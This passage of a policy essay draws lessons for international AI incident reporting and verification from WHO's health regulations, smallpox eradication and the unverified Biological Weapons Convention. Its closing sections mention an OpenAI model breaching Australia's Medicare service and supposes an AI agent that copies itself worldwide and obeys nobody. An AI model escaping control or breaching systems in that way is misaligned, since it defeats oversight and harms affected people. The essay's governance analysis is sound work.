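President Trump began withdrawing the United States from WHO on his first day back in office, and the exit took effect on 22 January 2026. The US health department's *Fact Sheet* blames WHO's handling of Covid-19, its refusal to reform and its lack of independence. The United States had been paying about $680 million a year, most of it voluntarily, which equals almost a third of WHO's current basic budget. The country left with about $260 million in fees unpaid, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*.

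The United States had already rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025 (HHS, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations*, 2025). Officials said the changes threatened American sovereignty and could let WHO "order global lockdowns". Experts quoted in *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called the lockdown claim "entirely untrue", and the text of the Regulations supports them. If a body that can only make recommendations provokes this reaction, an AI inspectorate with real powers would provoke a stronger one. Its designers should expect false claims about those powers and state the actual limits briefly enough to quote.

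China, by contrast, supported the Pandemic Agreement and promised WHO $500 million over five years as the United States prepared to leave. But it has not given investigators the right to enter its laboratories. Its AI diplomacy looks similar in that it offers technology but no inspections.

The EU proposed the treaty, but its members are divided. Italy and Poland abstained. Italy also rejected the amended Regulations at about the same time as Washington, according to 9colonne's *WHO*. Other members are still working to complete the deal. France's global health ambassador returned in November to help lead the talks on the annex, Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*.

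Britain supported the amendments, and its government told Parliament that WHO's advice would remain non-binding (Dalton, 2025, *International Health Regulations amendments*). Japan supported the agreement. Like several European countries, it has a large drug industry and prefers companies to share their technology voluntarily. The last dispute before the agreement's adoption was over whether this sharing should be voluntary, according to *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025).

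### Smallpox and the secret weapons programme

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated far more successfully against smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. A Soviet health official proposed eradicating it in 1958, and WHO began an intensive campaign in 1967, led by an American, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, while American experts helped run the campaign in West and Central Africa. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

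Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication. A cheap vaccine already existed, the virus infected only people, and its rash was easy to recognise. Both superpowers could stop vaccinating their own citizens once the disease was gone. WHO still checked what governments reported. Search teams kept looking for cases for at least two years after a country's last known one, and WHO offered a reward to anyone who reported a new case.

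In the same years, the Soviet Union was turning smallpox into a weapon. It had helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

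One warning came in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, 14 years after the ban took effect. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992.

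Governments spent six years drafting an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats but might expose defence work and company secrets. AI companies could make both objections today. Without inspections, governments had to rely on spies and defectors, who had taken 14 years to reveal the Soviet programme. In September 2025 Trump promised the UN an American-led effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, although he rejects global rules for AI itself.

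### What would carry over to AI

The four questions in the Regulations would adapt well to AI incidents. The OpenAI model's breach of Australia's Medicare service was unexpected and crossed a border, so two answers would have been yes. Rules like WHO's would have given the American government about three days to assess the breach and report it, whereas Australia waited months to hear about it.

The deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had told the US government. The Regulations bind states, but a private laboratory in Wuhan was among the first to see signs of a new virus. In AI, companies will almost always know about an incident first, so each government would need a law requiring its companies to report within hours. Developers could also sign contracts with an international body to report incidents, an approach based on the contracts in the Pandemic Agreement. Companies could refuse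 to sign, so governments would need to offer something in return, such as easier access to their markets.

A reporting system should also avoid punishing those who report. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from the region. The bans gave the next government to find a dangerous variant a reason to delay announcing it. A company that reported a runaway model might likewise face lawsuits and lose customers, while a rival that kept quiet would not. Regulators could reduce penalties for companies that report promptly and reserve the heaviest fines for concealment.

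In January 2012 about 40 influenza researchers agreed to pause experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but continued the pause for a year while governments wrote new safety rules. This is a hopeful precedent for pacing AI development, although it involved few laboratories, most were publicly funded, and none were competing for billions of dollars.

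International law has not gone much further since. Under the Pandemic Agreement, adopted by WHO (2025), countries are to plan for laboratory safety but mostly set their own standards. No international body can forbid an experiment that might start a pandemic. MIRI's proposed ban on some AI research would therefore be stricter than anything governments have accepted for viruses, where the danger is better understood.

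Benefit sharing would be harder to arrange for AI. A country with an outbreak has samples that drug companies need, but most countries have nothing comparable to offer an AI developer. They could promise not to build or host dangerous models, but that promise may be worth little to the United States while they have few chips. An AI body could still share benefits out of fairness or to attract members, but poorer countries would have less power to insist on it.

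Pandemics differ from AI in what governments would lose by cooperating. A virus gives no government a strategic advantage during an outbreak, and a government that hides the outbreak usually suffers too. A frontier model earns money and may provide military power, and warning others about what it did also reveals its capabilities to rivals. Even in health, governments cooperated less once they had something valuable to keep, such as vaccines or secret weapons.

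AI incidents differ in this respect. An agent that has copied itself onto computers around the world and obeys nobody is like a virus, and every government would want it gone. A powerful new model that remains under its developer's control is more like the Soviet weapons programme, because its owner has strong reasons to hide it. The four powers could probably agree to warn one another about escaped agents long before they agreed to disclose new models, although the same laboratory might produce both.
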